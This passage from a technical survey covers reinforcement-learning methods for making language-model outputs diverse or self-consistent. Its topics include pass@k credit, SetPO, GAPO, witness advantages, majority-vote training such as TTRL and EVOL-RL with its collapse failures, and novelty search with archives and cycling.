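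Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, also average over every subset, and they offer more than one way to divide the credit. Their basic rule credits an output with every successful set it belongs to. In the example, each correct output earns 0.5 and each wrong one 0.357, since a wrong answer often has a correct companion. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that such a rule takes positive steps towards some wrong answers, although it is right on average. The version that Walder and Karkhanis mainly test uses marginal contributions, so a correct output earns credit only for sets in which it is the only correct output. This is true of 20 of the 70 sets for each correct output, so each earns 0.286, and each wrong output earns 0.

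The table shows what a correct output receives in a group of eight with k = 4:

| Correct outputs | Estimated pass@4 | Marginal credit (Walder and Karkhanis) | Advantage (Chen and colleagues) | Advantage in ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 0.786 | 0.286 | 0.52 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 0.929 | 0.143 | 0.28 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 0.986 | 0.057 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.77 |
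| 6 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

When the number of correct outputs rises from one to four, the GRPO advantage shrinks by a factor of less than three, but the values in both pass@4 columns shrink by a factor of more than eight. Pass@k training shifts credit to prompts on which success is rare and, unlike GRPO's division by the standard deviation, gives almost no weight to nearly solved ones.

The marginal credits are never negative, so their average is positive whenever any output has a positive credit. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* argues that Walder and Karkhanis's estimators can overestimate advantages, and presents an estimator whose expected advantage is zero.

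### Does pass@k training reward variety?

Chen and colleagues argue that a policy trained on pass@k should learn to produce k candidates that differ from each other. For a single prompt, this doesn't follow. The k outputs are independent samples, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its gradient is

k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p

This gradient points in the same direction as ∇p and differs only in size. For k = 4, the factor multiplying ∇p is 3.4 at a 5% success rate, 0.5 at 50% and 0.004 at 90%. As with an ordinary correctness reward, repeating one correct method scores as well as using five different ones.

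Variety helps when the policy can't predict which method a problem needs. Suppose method A solves 60% of a family of similar-looking problems and method B solves the other 40%. Always choosing A gives the best possible pass@1, 60%, but pass@4 is also 60%. Choosing between the methods at random lowers pass@1 to 50% but raises pass@4 to 94%, because four attempts usually include both methods. Pass@k training also stops reinforcing correct answers once a prompt is mostly solved, so one method has less time to displace the others.

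With graded scores, the group's value is the best score among its k outputs, which favours risk. In the earlier example, safe responses score 6 and risky ones score 7 or 0. The expected best of four is 6 for the safe kind and 6.9 for the risky kind, even though the risky kind has a lower average. This suits a user who can check all four outputs and keep the best, but a user who sees only one does better on average with the safe kind.

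Walder and Karkhanis trained two models on maths problems with different values of k. On the MATH benchmark, the results were:

| Trained to maximise | Gemma2-9B, pass@1 | Gemma2-9B, pass@16 | Llama3.1-8B, pass@1 | Llama3.1-8B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 22.2% | 42.6% | 51.2% | 56.8% |
| pass@2 | 21.5% | 45.3% | 49.7% | 58.7% |
| pass@4 | 21.3% | 47.1% | 49.2% | 59.3% |
| pass@8 | 20.7% | 48.4% | 48.6% | 61.9% |

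Training for pass@8 raised pass@16 by 5 to 6 points and lowered pass@1 by 1.5 to 2.5 points. Walder and Karkhanis could improve both by lowering k during training. Chen and colleagues report no loss of pass@1, but they started from models already trained for pass@1 in the ordinary way. The two findings are compatible if pass@1 drops mainly in models that still have a lot to learn about getting single answers right.

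### SetPO: the value of a spread-out group

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, go back to diversity as the group's value but replace the plain average distance. They embed each output and measure similarity with a *kernel*, here the cosine similarity limited to the range from 0 to 1. An output's *local mass*, μ, is its average similarity to its siblings, so it is high in a crowded neighbourhood. The group's value is

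V(S) = average over the group of −log(1 + μ)

Each output's credit is its marginal contribution to V, and SetPO adds a small multiple of it to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

If the formula used −μ instead of the logarithm, V would be the average pairwise distance minus 1, and an output's credit would again be its mean distance minus the group's average. The logarithm penalizes an increase in similarity up to twice as heavily for an isolated output as for one surrounded by copies. The difference can be slight. With a similarity of 1 between the two bug jokes and 0 for all other pairs, SetPO's credits are −0.14 for each bug joke and +0.13 for each of the others, compared with −0.17 and +0.17 under the plain average. Every term in SetPO comes from pairwise similarities, although Li and colleagues present the method as a departure from pairwise comparisons.

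SetPO does not limit its diversity bonus to correct answers, so an unusual wrong answer also gets one. The bonus is too small to matter much in a mixed group, where some answers are right and some are wrong. V lies between −0.69 and 0, and the multiplier was 0.05 in the main GRPO experiments, so the added term is never larger than 0.035 in magnitude. In a mixed group of six, a correct answer has an advantage of at least 0.45 and a wrong one has at most −0.45. But when all six answers are right or all six are wrong, the diversity term is the only reward signal. If all are wrong, it favours the answer least like the others, which may be useful exploration or just noise.

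The reported gains are large for such a small term. Li and colleagues trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with six outputs per prompt, and averaged single-attempt accuracy over six benchmarks and five random seeds. GSPO in the table is a variant of GRPO that works with the probability of the whole response:

| Base algorithm | 1.5B model, alone | 1.5B model, with SetPO | 7B model, alone | 7B model, with SetPO |
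|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.4% | 46.7% | 47.2% | 52.8% |
| GSPO | 43.2% | 45.2% | 48.4% | 51.1% |
| DAPO | 44.7% | 46.7% | 51.7% | 53.8% |

The improvement appears with all three algorithms. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 15.4% with GRPO and 21.6% with SetPO added. A 32-billion-parameter model gained almost 5 points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The embeddings added less than 10% to training time. GSM8K is an easy training set for these models, so many groups probably contained only correct answers, and the diversity term has the most influence in those groups.

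The evidence that SetPO preserves different strategies is weaker. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the number of problems with at least two distinct correct solutions rose from 351 to 415, and the average number of distinct solutions to those problems rose from 2.3 to 3.5. But solutions counted as distinct can differ very little. In one example, Li and colleagues list seven expressions for 63, and most of them only reorder the terms of two basic solutions, such as 54/3 + 24 + 21 and 24 + 54/3 + 21. They also present two approaches to an olympiad problem about number bases as different, but both set up the digit equation, propose trying each base in turn, and then state the answer without doing the search.

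### Steering a group towards equal frequencies

More variety is not always the aim. Someone who asks a model to pick a country from a list at random wants every country to come up equally often. Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, call their method for this GAPO. If there are L valid answers and a share f of the valid outputs in the group gave the same answer as this one, its reward is

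1 − (f − 1/L)

An invalid answer gets −1. Suppose the list is Japan, Canada, Spain and Mexico, and of eight outputs, five are Japan, two are Canada and one is Spain. Each Japan output gets 0.625, each Canada output gets 1 and the Spain output gets 1.125. Mexico gets no direct reward because none of the outputs is Mexico, and it becomes more likely only as Japan loses probability.

The target frequency in the formula, 1/L, adds the same amount to every valid answer, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean in a group where all answers are valid. This leaves 1 − f, the share of the group with a different answer, so GAPO is a diversity reward with a distance of 0 between identical answers and 1 between different ones. By the half-gradient result, it raises the probability that two samples differ, which is highest when all valid answers are equally likely.

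Anschel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on random lists of 4 to 12 items. On lists from new categories, the trained models sampled items almost uniformly. They also gave more varied answers to prompts without a list, such as naming a city. Across 500 samples per prompt, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 147 different answers, up from 24. The effect on other abilities was mixed. GSM8K accuracy fell from 83.5% to 77.2% under strict answer-format rules but rose from 86.5% to 90.5% under flexible ones. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, fell from 67.5% to 65.6%.

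Counting identical answers doesn't work for stories, because no two are the same. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) uses a language model to label each story's genre, style and tone, and sets an ideal count for each label. With eight stories and three styles, the ideal counts are three, three and two. A story's reward depends on how close its style's count is to an ideal count. A separate reward discourages reusing the names of characters and places, and stories below a quality threshold get no diversity reward.

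Unlike GAPO, this rule penalises counts that are too low as well as those that are too high. If the three styles appear five times, twice and once, their stories earn 0.6, 1 and 0.8. The rarest style, which the policy should use more, earns less than the style that already has an ideal count. With counts of four, three and one, the most common and rarest styles both earn 0.8. The problem disappears when there are many labels and few stories, because the ideal count for each label is then 0 or 1. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos report diversity scores more than 9% higher on average than those of alternative methods, with response quality preserved. Part of that gain may come from the first stage of their training, which continues pretraining on novels and stories.

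### Matching a stated distribution

Many useful target distributions are not uniform. A model that simulates survey respondents should give each answer as often as people do, and one that simulates a biased coin should match the coin's bias. Arabi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to flip a coin that lands on heads with probability 0.005, and it assigned heads a probability of 0.678. For most of the distributions they tried, the model could state the parameters correctly but sampled from a quite different distribution.

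Their *witness advantage* compares an outcome's target probability, q, with its frequency among the siblings, f:

A = 2(q − f)

Suppose the target is 10% heads and a group of ten flips contains three heads and seven tails. For a head, two of the other nine flips match, so A = 2(0.1 − 2/9) = −0.24. For a tail, six match, so A = 2(0.9 − 6/9) = +0.47. A diversity reward would instead give heads the higher reward, because they are rarer in the group, and push the coin towards 50%.

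Before GRPO subtracts the group's mean, the expected update follows the negative gradient of the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the target's, including the factor of 2 that was missing from the half-gradient result. Subtracting the mean introduces a small bias towards fewer outcomes. In a group of 64, this shifts the ideal solution by at most 0.016 in *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities.

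To compare this with group-wide credit, Arabi and colleagues also scored whole groups by the total variation distance between their frequencies and the target. At each step, they sampled 256 outputs for one prompt, split them into four groups of 64, and gave every output its group's score minus the average of the four. Runs with the witness advantage also used 256 samples per step, spread over four prompts.

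On the training targets without long tails of rare outcomes, group-wide credit left the median distance to the target at about 0.55, where it had started, while the witness advantage reduced it to 0.13. With new parameters for the same types of distribution, the witness advantage came closer to the target in each of three runs. The difference was smaller on new types of distribution, where the witness advantage removed 34% to 39% of the error, depending on group size, and group-wide credit removed 25% to 31%. The confidence intervals overlapped at every group size.

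So the case for per-output credit is strong on familiar distributions but unsettled on new ones. The methods compared also differ in more than how they divide credit, because the group score is biased. Even a perfect sampler's 64 draws don't match the target exactly, and the mismatch worsens the score. For a target with one outcome at 90% and 64 rare outcomes sharing the rest, sampling correctly gives an expected distance of 0.106, which is worse than the 0.100 from always choosing the common outcome. Rewarding each output for its marginal contribution to this score would reduce the noise but keep the bias.

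The size of the credit matters as well as its sign. A version that gave only +1, 0 or −1 did about as well as the full witness advantage on most targets. On the long-tailed targets, it ended at a distance of 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full version, because it doesn't distinguish an outcome that should appear once in a hundred samples from one that should appear once in a thousand.

Arabi and colleagues also trained a model to be diverse without a target, by rewarding valid answers and adding a bonus for randomness in its token choices. They measured how much further each model was from the target than a perfect sampler would be with the same number of draws. On the training targets without long tails, the median was 0.477 before training, 0.101 with the witness advantage and 0.663 with the diversity bonus, so the bonus made sampling worse than no training. The bonus rewards randomness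 in general and doesn't compare siblings, so this experiment is not a direct test of methods like DARLING or SetPO. But any reward that only pushes outputs apart will have trouble when one answer should come up almost every time, as with a coin heavily biased toward tails.

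## Rewarding agreement with the rest of the group

A maths problem with one right answer is another case where every output should give the same answer. If the trainer has no answer key, it can reward outputs for agreeing with the others in their group instead of differing from them. The usual method samples a group of responses, takes the most common final answer as the label, and gives a reward of 1 to every response that matches it and 0 to the rest. This *majority-vote reward* relies on mistakes leading to many different answers while correct solutions all reach the same one.

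### TTRL

*TTRL* (Test-Time Reinforcement Learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on the same questions it is later tested on, but without using the answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question, a vote among the responses sets the label, and GRPO then trains the model on 32 of them. Zuo and colleagues train a separate copy of each model on each benchmark. The table gives single-attempt accuracy before and after training. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

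| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% → 23.3% | 34.8% → 56.6% | 60.5% → 80.5% | 31.8% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
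| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

When rewarded for agreement with the group, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much on MATH-500 as it did when trained on the correct answers. Some of these gains probably come from learning to finish responses within the 3,072-token limit. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the 1.5B model's average response length fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. The gains were smaller on harder problems. When Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on each difficulty level separately, it gained 45 points on the easiest and 17 on the hardest.

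On AIME 2024, the label chosen by Qwen2.5-Math-7B's vote was initially right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. When the label is wrong, a response with a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of responses, so roughly 0.63 × 0.166, or 10%, of the rewards should be wrong, which is close to the measured 8%.

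Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why TTRL works on hard questions. But the 92% overstates the quality of the signal, because when the label is wrong, every response with a positive advantage is also wrong, so the update for that question favours a wrong answer.

### A model with two answers

Suppose every response to a prompt ends in A or B, and the policy chooses A with probability p. If each response earns the share of its siblings that agree with it, A earns p on average and B earns 1 − p. If a single parameter controls the choice, with larger values favouring A, the average push on it is

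p(1 − p) × (A's reward − B's reward) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so the model ends up always giving whichever answer was more common at the start. At an even split it is zero, but any chance imbalance in the samples moves p toward one answer or the other.

Paying for difference swaps the two rewards. The last factor becomes 1 − 2p, and the policy settles at one half from either side. Neither rule depends on which answer is right:

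| Correct answer's share at the start | After training on agreement | After training on difference |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 50% |
| 60% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% | 50% |

If A is wrong and starts at 60%, rewarding agreement eliminates the right answer, and extra attempts can't recover it. Rewarding difference raises the right answer from 40% to 50%, so at least one of four attempts is right 94% of the time, but someone still has to work out which one. If A is wrong and starts at 10%, rewarding agreement eliminates it, while rewarding difference raises it to 50%.

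TTRL rewards a response for matching the answer that wins the vote, not for how many other responses agree with it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) shows that with two possible answers, the chance that the vote fails to pick the policy's more common answer shrinks exponentially with the number of votes. When that answer is wrong, more votes therefore make it more likely to win. For example, a right answer with a 40% share wins a vote of nine responses 27% of the time, but a vote of 63 only about 5% of the time.

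When there are many possible answers, the right one can win the vote with less than half of the responses, as long as it is more common than each of the others. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that majority-vote training converges to the initial majority answer. Their proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises with every update, so much of the conclusion is already assumed.

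A TTRL run by Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, ended much as the model predicts. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Before training, it solved 10.0% of them with one attempt and 32.4% with sixteen. Afterwards, both figures were 16.7%, so it always solved five problems and never solved the other 25.

### Why wrong votes can still help

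After TTRL training, single responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right more often than the majority vote of 64 responses had been before training. The two-answer model implies that training can't beat the policy's initial majority vote, but it treats each prompt separately. Training on some prompts must therefore have improved the answers to others.

Because all prompts share the same parameters, training on one prompt also changes the model's output on others. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) measured this effect in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. In batches of 64 or more prompts, a prompt's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 prompts, but the combined update still raised the expected number of correct answers on 82% of them.

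This works because updates from wrong labels point in different directions and mostly cancel, while updates from correct labels add up. On five models, the average majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the average update from correct labels, within measurement error. Wilson and colleagues also corrupted the correct rewards. Flipping 20% of them at random left the direction unchanged, but choosing which 20% to flip by response length lowered the cosine similarity with the true direction to 0.29. When they flipped 31% by length, the similarity was negative.

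So the effect of wrong labels depends on whether they share a pattern. This also fits an odd result from He and colleagues, who trained a model on 32 problems chosen because nearly all of their majority answers were wrong. The model's accuracy on two other benchmarks still improved.

Matching directions at each step don't guarantee equally good results. After 20 steps, Wilson and colleagues' majority-vote run raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 with correct labels. But the accuracy of a 64-response vote rose by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 with correct labels. Training on majority votes mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would already have reached by voting.

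### Collapse into one answer

In longer runs, accuracy usually collapses. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on DAPO's collection of about 17,000 competition problems. At first, accuracy on three held-out benchmarks rose as fast as it did with correct labels, and it roughly doubled. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training with correct labels eventually reached, and then fell sharply. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

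This answer earns the maximum reward because all the responses in every group agree. This is a worse failure than the one in the two-answer model, where the responses to each prompt converge on the answer that was initially most likely. The error is also shared across prompts, so it doesn't cancel across a batch.

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several models with rewards of this kind and often saw accuracy improve early and then drop sharply. As accuracy dropped, the number of different final answers per batch fell rapidly, and eventually a model gave the same answer to whole batches of problems.

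He and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by tuning the sampling temperature, batch size, group size and penalty for drifting from the starting model. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. They also trained seven models with settings chosen to speed up collapse, and the share of rewards that matched an answer key fell below 1% after 14 to 195 steps, depending on the model. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct labels, so He and colleagues suggest using these fast-collapsing runs as a test of a base model that takes little compute.

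Whether training collapses depends heavily on the number of training problems. Over 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but did with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues offer a plausible reason. On a small set, the model soon gives unanimous answers to every problem, so all advantages become zero and learning stops. A large set keeps supplying problems on which its answers still differ, so training keeps pushing the model toward a single answer that earns reward on every problem. This helps explain why TTRL, which trains on small test sets, appears much more stable.

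Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- Stopping early worked well, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out benchmark. A labelled sample of 1% of the training problems was enough to find the peak.
- Training on the easiest third of the problems prevented collapse for three passes through the data. The size of the majority was enough to pick out these problems, so this needed no answer key.
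- Taking the labels from votes by the untrained model, and never updating them, kept training stable with similar accuracy.

Fixed labels make the reward absolute, and giving the same answer to every problem no longer earns a high reward because the labels differ between problems. But the labels can't improve as the model does. Wilson and colleagues found that a frozen model's labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the update that correct labels would give.

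Another option is to ignore weak majorities. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the winning answer only when the vote meets strict criteria. This should remove many unreliable labels, but Wang and colleagues point out that a wrong answer can also win decisively, in which case the error can't be detected from the votes.

Ye and colleagues reward each response according to how common its answer is, as in the two-answer model, but exclude the answer's tokens from the update so that training affects only the reasoning before it. They also ask the model to compare pairs of solutions and count the resulting answers as extra votes. Across nine benchmarks, their Qwen2.5-7B model averaged 43.3%, compared with 41.4% for the best majority-voting checkpoint and 43.9% for training with correct labels.

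### Adding a bonus for rare answers

A trainer can also reward both agreement and rarity. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) add a bonus of −c × log(share) to the majority-vote reward, where the share is the fraction of the group that gave the same answer. They calculate how large c must be for a rare answer to earn more than the majority answer. Near collapse, a typical group of eight has seven copies of A and one B. Each A earns 1 + c log(8/7), and B earns c log 8. B earns more if c log 7 is greater than 1, so c must exceed 0.51.

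They tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. After 200 steps without the bonus, the model had collapsed onto one answer on 66% to 79% of the problems that weren't already close to unanimous. With c = 0.6, the figure was at most 2%. Adding the same bonus after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, instead of before, didn't prevent collapse.

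| | Before training | Majority vote | With bonus, c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| Pass@32 | not given | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Best of 32, chosen by a reward model | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more correct answers available but gave up nearly all of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. When a reward model chose among 32 responses, the untrained model did better than either trained one. Hwang and Hwang also prove, for a single prompt, that a bonus treating all answers alike never changes their order, so it can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing but can't make it the majority.

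### EVOL-RL

EVOL-RL, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, rewards agreement on the answer and difference in the reasoning. Majority voting divides the responses into a majority and a minority. Each response then gets a novelty score based on the embedding of its reasoning:

novelty = 1 − (½ × average similarity to its own side + ½ × highest similarity to any other response)

The trainer rescales novelty to run from 0 to 1, separately for majority and minority responses. More novel responses earn more within each group. Majority responses earn between 0.5 and 1 and minority responses between −1 and −0.5, so a minority response always earns less than a majority one, however novel it is. A response without a valid answer earns −1.

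For a group with five majority and three minority responses, and evenly spaced novelty scores on each side, the GRPO advantages are:

| Response | Majority vote alone | EVOL-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, most novel | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| Majority, least novel | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Minority, most novel | −1.29 | −0.92 |
| Minority, least novel | −1.29 | −1.58 |

EVOL-RL still makes a correct minority answer less likely, though more slowly if its reasoning is unusual. When all responses agree, majority voting gives no signal, but EVOL-RL still favors the more novel ones. With eight evenly spaced novelty scores, the advantages run from −1.53 to +1.53. Because the scores are always rescaled to the full range, the advantages can be this large even if the solutions barely differ.

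EVOL-RL also uses an entropy bonus, which rewards random token choices, and DAPO's looser limit on unlikely tokens. Zhou and colleagues removed each part in turn. The table shows pass@1 and pass@16 on AIME 2025, which was not in either training set:

| Version | Trained on MATH-500 | Trained on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, untrained | 5.5% / 30.0% | 5.5% / 30.0% |
| TTRL | 7.2% / 29.9% | 4.6% / 18.5% |
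| EVOL-RL | 16.1% / 41.9% | 17.1% / 42.0% |
| Without novelty | 11.1% / 34.8% | 15.9% / 37.4% |
| Without the entropy bonus | 14.7% / 34.3% | 6.6% / 27.8% |
| Without the looser limit | 11.4% / 31.3% | 8.1% / 31.1% |
| Without the entropy bonus or looser limit | 12.5% / 37.4% | 9.2% / 32.2% |

When the model is trained on AIME 2024, the entropy bonus and looser limit account for most of the gain, since the version without novelty loses only 1.2 points in pass@1 and 4.6 in pass@16. Removing either one alone hurt performance more than removing both, so their effects aren't additive. Novelty matters more when the model is trained on MATH-500. Zhou and colleagues report that removing it caused the largest drop in pass@16 on hard benchmarks. That holds for AIME 2024, where pass@16 fell from 43.2% to 27.0%, but on AIME 2025 removing the looser limit lowered pass@16 more.

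Some prompts get at least one correct response even when the majority answer is wrong. Between steps 40 and 105 of training on MATH-500, the share of wrong-majority prompts for which this was true fell from 45% to 38% under TTRL and rose from 45% to 56% under EVOL-RL. EVOL-RL's reward penalises every minority response, so it can't explain the rise by itself. The entropy bonus and learning from other prompts probably contributed, and the set of prompts with wrong majorities also changes during training.

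The same three additions also raised GRPO's pass@16 when a checker supplied the correct labels, by 12.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9.0 on AIME 2025. Much of EVOL-RL's advantage over TTRL may therefore come from general improvements to GRPO rather than from fixing problems specific to voting.

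## Novelty search and its archive of past behaviours

A policy can earn the same diversity reward in every update by repeating one set of eight different answers. A *novelty reward* also compares an output with earlier ones, so it shrinks as the policy repeats itself. Lehman and Stanley built novelty search on this idea in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). Novelty search breeds from the candidates that behave least like earlier ones, regardless of how well they perform.

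### How the score works

The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run each candidate, such as a neural network that steers a robot, and record a *behaviour description*, a list of numbers that summarises what it did.
2. Compute the candidate's novelty, which is the average distance from its description to the k nearest descriptions in the current population and the archive.
3. Select the most novel candidates and mutate them to produce the next generation.
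4. Add some of the candidates to the archive.

Suppose robots move along a corridor, each robot's behaviour description is the position in metres where it stops, and k is 2. The archive holds the positions 1, 2 and 4, and the three robots in the current population stop at 3, 5 and 9. The robot that stops at 9 has its nearest neighbours at 5 and 4, which are 4 and 5 metres away, so its novelty is (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5.

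| Robot stops at | Novelty, population and archive | Novelty, population only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 5 |

The robot at 9 becomes the parent of the next generation and enters the archive. If its offspring stop at 7, 9 and 10, they score 2, 0.5 and 1. The score for stopping at 9 has fallen from 4.5 to 0.5 in one generation. The offspring at 7, which turned back into the gap between 4 and 9, is the most novel.

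The last column shows the archive's effect. Without the archive, the robot at 3 looks more novel than the one at 5, even though earlier robots have already stopped on both sides of 3.

### The maze and walking experiments

The argument for ignoring performance is based on *deception*, which occurs when a sensible measure of progress leads a search into a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011) built two deceptive mazes for *Abandoning Objectives*. A simulated robot has to reach a goal, but several dead ends pass close to the goal, so a search that rewards closeness favours robots that get stuck in them. In the harder maze, the search must go through candidates that finish much farther from the goal before it finds one that reaches it.

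The maze experiments compared novelty search with a search that rewarded closeness to the goal and one that selected parents at random. All three used NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. The behaviour description was the robot's final position, so novelty and closeness were computed from the same information. Each method had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 candidate evaluations per run.

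| Selection by | Medium maze, runs solved | Medium maze, average evaluations | Hard maze, runs solved | Hard maze, average evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 | 35,109 |
| Closeness to goal | 40 | 56,334 | 3 | not given |
| Random choice | 21 | not given | 4 | not given |

On the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than choosing parents at random. Another passage of the paper gives 4 successes for closeness instead of 3, which doesn't change the conclusion. Comparison with the random runs also shows that novelty search is more than undirected wandering.

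The second test was a simulated two-legged robot that had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Almost all early controllers fall over, and rewarding distance favours those that fall the farthest forward. A controller that has begun to swing its legs rhythmically may fall sooner and score lower. For novelty search, the description of a controller's behaviour was the position of the robot's centre of mass at every second. Over 50 runs, the best walkers covered 4.04 metres on average with novelty search and 2.88 metres when distance was rewarded. The longest walks were 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with the distance reward.

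Novelty search did much worse when Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze. The robot could then leave the maze and reach new final positions in the empty space outside by slightly changing its heading, without any skill at avoiding walls. Novelty search solved this version in 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2 of 100, which is not a significant difference. So the success in the enclosed maze depended on the walls, which left the robot few ways to behave differently other than getting further through the maze.

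### Which past behaviours to compare with

The most thorough comparison of reference sets is by Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (2015). They used six mazes, ran each setting 30 times per maze, and measured both how often the search reached the goal and how evenly its candidates covered the maze. They tried three kinds of archive with different values of k, in a population of 200:

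| Archive | Values of k with the highest success rates |
|---|---|
| None | 5 to 15 |
| Six most novel candidates of each generation | 15 to 100 |
| Six random candidates of each generation | 5 to 100 |

Adding candidates to the archive at random gave the highest success rates and the most even coverage. The original rule instead admits only candidates whose novelty exceeds a threshold. One argument for random entry is that storing the most novel candidates immediately lowers the scores of the areas around them, which may deserve more exploration. Varying the number added per generation from 2 to 14 made no significant difference to the success rate.

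With k = 5 and no archive, the success rate was not significantly different from the best result with either kind of archive. But with no archive and k = 199, where novelty is the average distance to every other individual in the population, performance was worse than with any other evolutionary setting.

If five robots stop at 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10 metres along a line, the one at 5 is the most isolated. Its nearest neighbour is 4 metres away, while every other robot has one within 1 metre. Yet its average distance to the others is 4.5 metres, the lowest of the five, while the robots at 0 and 10 each average 6.25 metres. Averaging over all the robots rewards the edges of the space and neglects gaps in the middle. Diversity rewards that average embedding distances over a whole group can have the same effect.

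A growing archive makes each novelty score slower to compute, so most archives have a size limit. Lehman and Stanley limited theirs to 250 entries, the size of the population, and overwrote the oldest entry whenever a new one arrived. With this limit, novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs, after an average of 38,324 evaluations, which was not significantly different from the result with an unlimited archive.

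### Cycling

An archive of limited size can cause *cycling*, in which the search returns to behaviours because they have dropped out of the archive and look new again. Suppose the corridor archive has room for three positions and drops the oldest. When it holds 1, 2 and 4, a robot that stops at 2 has a novelty of 0.5 relative to the archive. After the search adds 9, 7 and 10, the same robot has a novelty of 6.

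*BR-NS* proposes two tests for cycling. Both rescore an earlier generation's population with the novelty function of each later generation. The first test checks whether the later scores are, on average, lower than the original score. The second counts how many times the score rises clearly above its lowest point after reaching it. A population whose novelty falls from 10 to 2 and then rises to 8 could pass the first test, but the second would detect the rise.

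They applied the tests to a simulated four-legged "ant" in a large maze. The behaviour description consisted of 32 numbers, the coordinates of 16 points along the ant's path. With archives of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 entries, the novelty of old populations first fell and then began to rise, in some cases above its original value. All three sizes passed the first test but did badly on the second, though larger archives did better. On an ordinary two-dimensional maze with an archive of up to 10,000 entries, they found no cycling.

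This is evidence that cycling occurs, but not that it does much harm. Each archive size had only three runs, and a task reward also guided selection. Every version found a solution within the first hundred generations. The archives grew by 10 entries per generation, so none could have been full by then. The early successes therefore don't show how a full archive would affect the search.

BR-NS (Behavior Recognition based Novelty Search) replaces the archive with two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights. The second learns to reproduce the first network's output for the behaviours that the search has visited. A behaviour's novelty is the difference between the two outputs, which should be larger for less familiar behaviours. Similar prediction errors serve as exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning.

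BR-NS did better than all three archives on both cycling tests. Its scoring took about as long as with an archive of 2,000 and a quarter as long as with one of 6,000. But the scores fluctuate while the second network trains, and BR-NS took slightly longer to cover the whole space on the two-dimensional maze.

### When going back is useful

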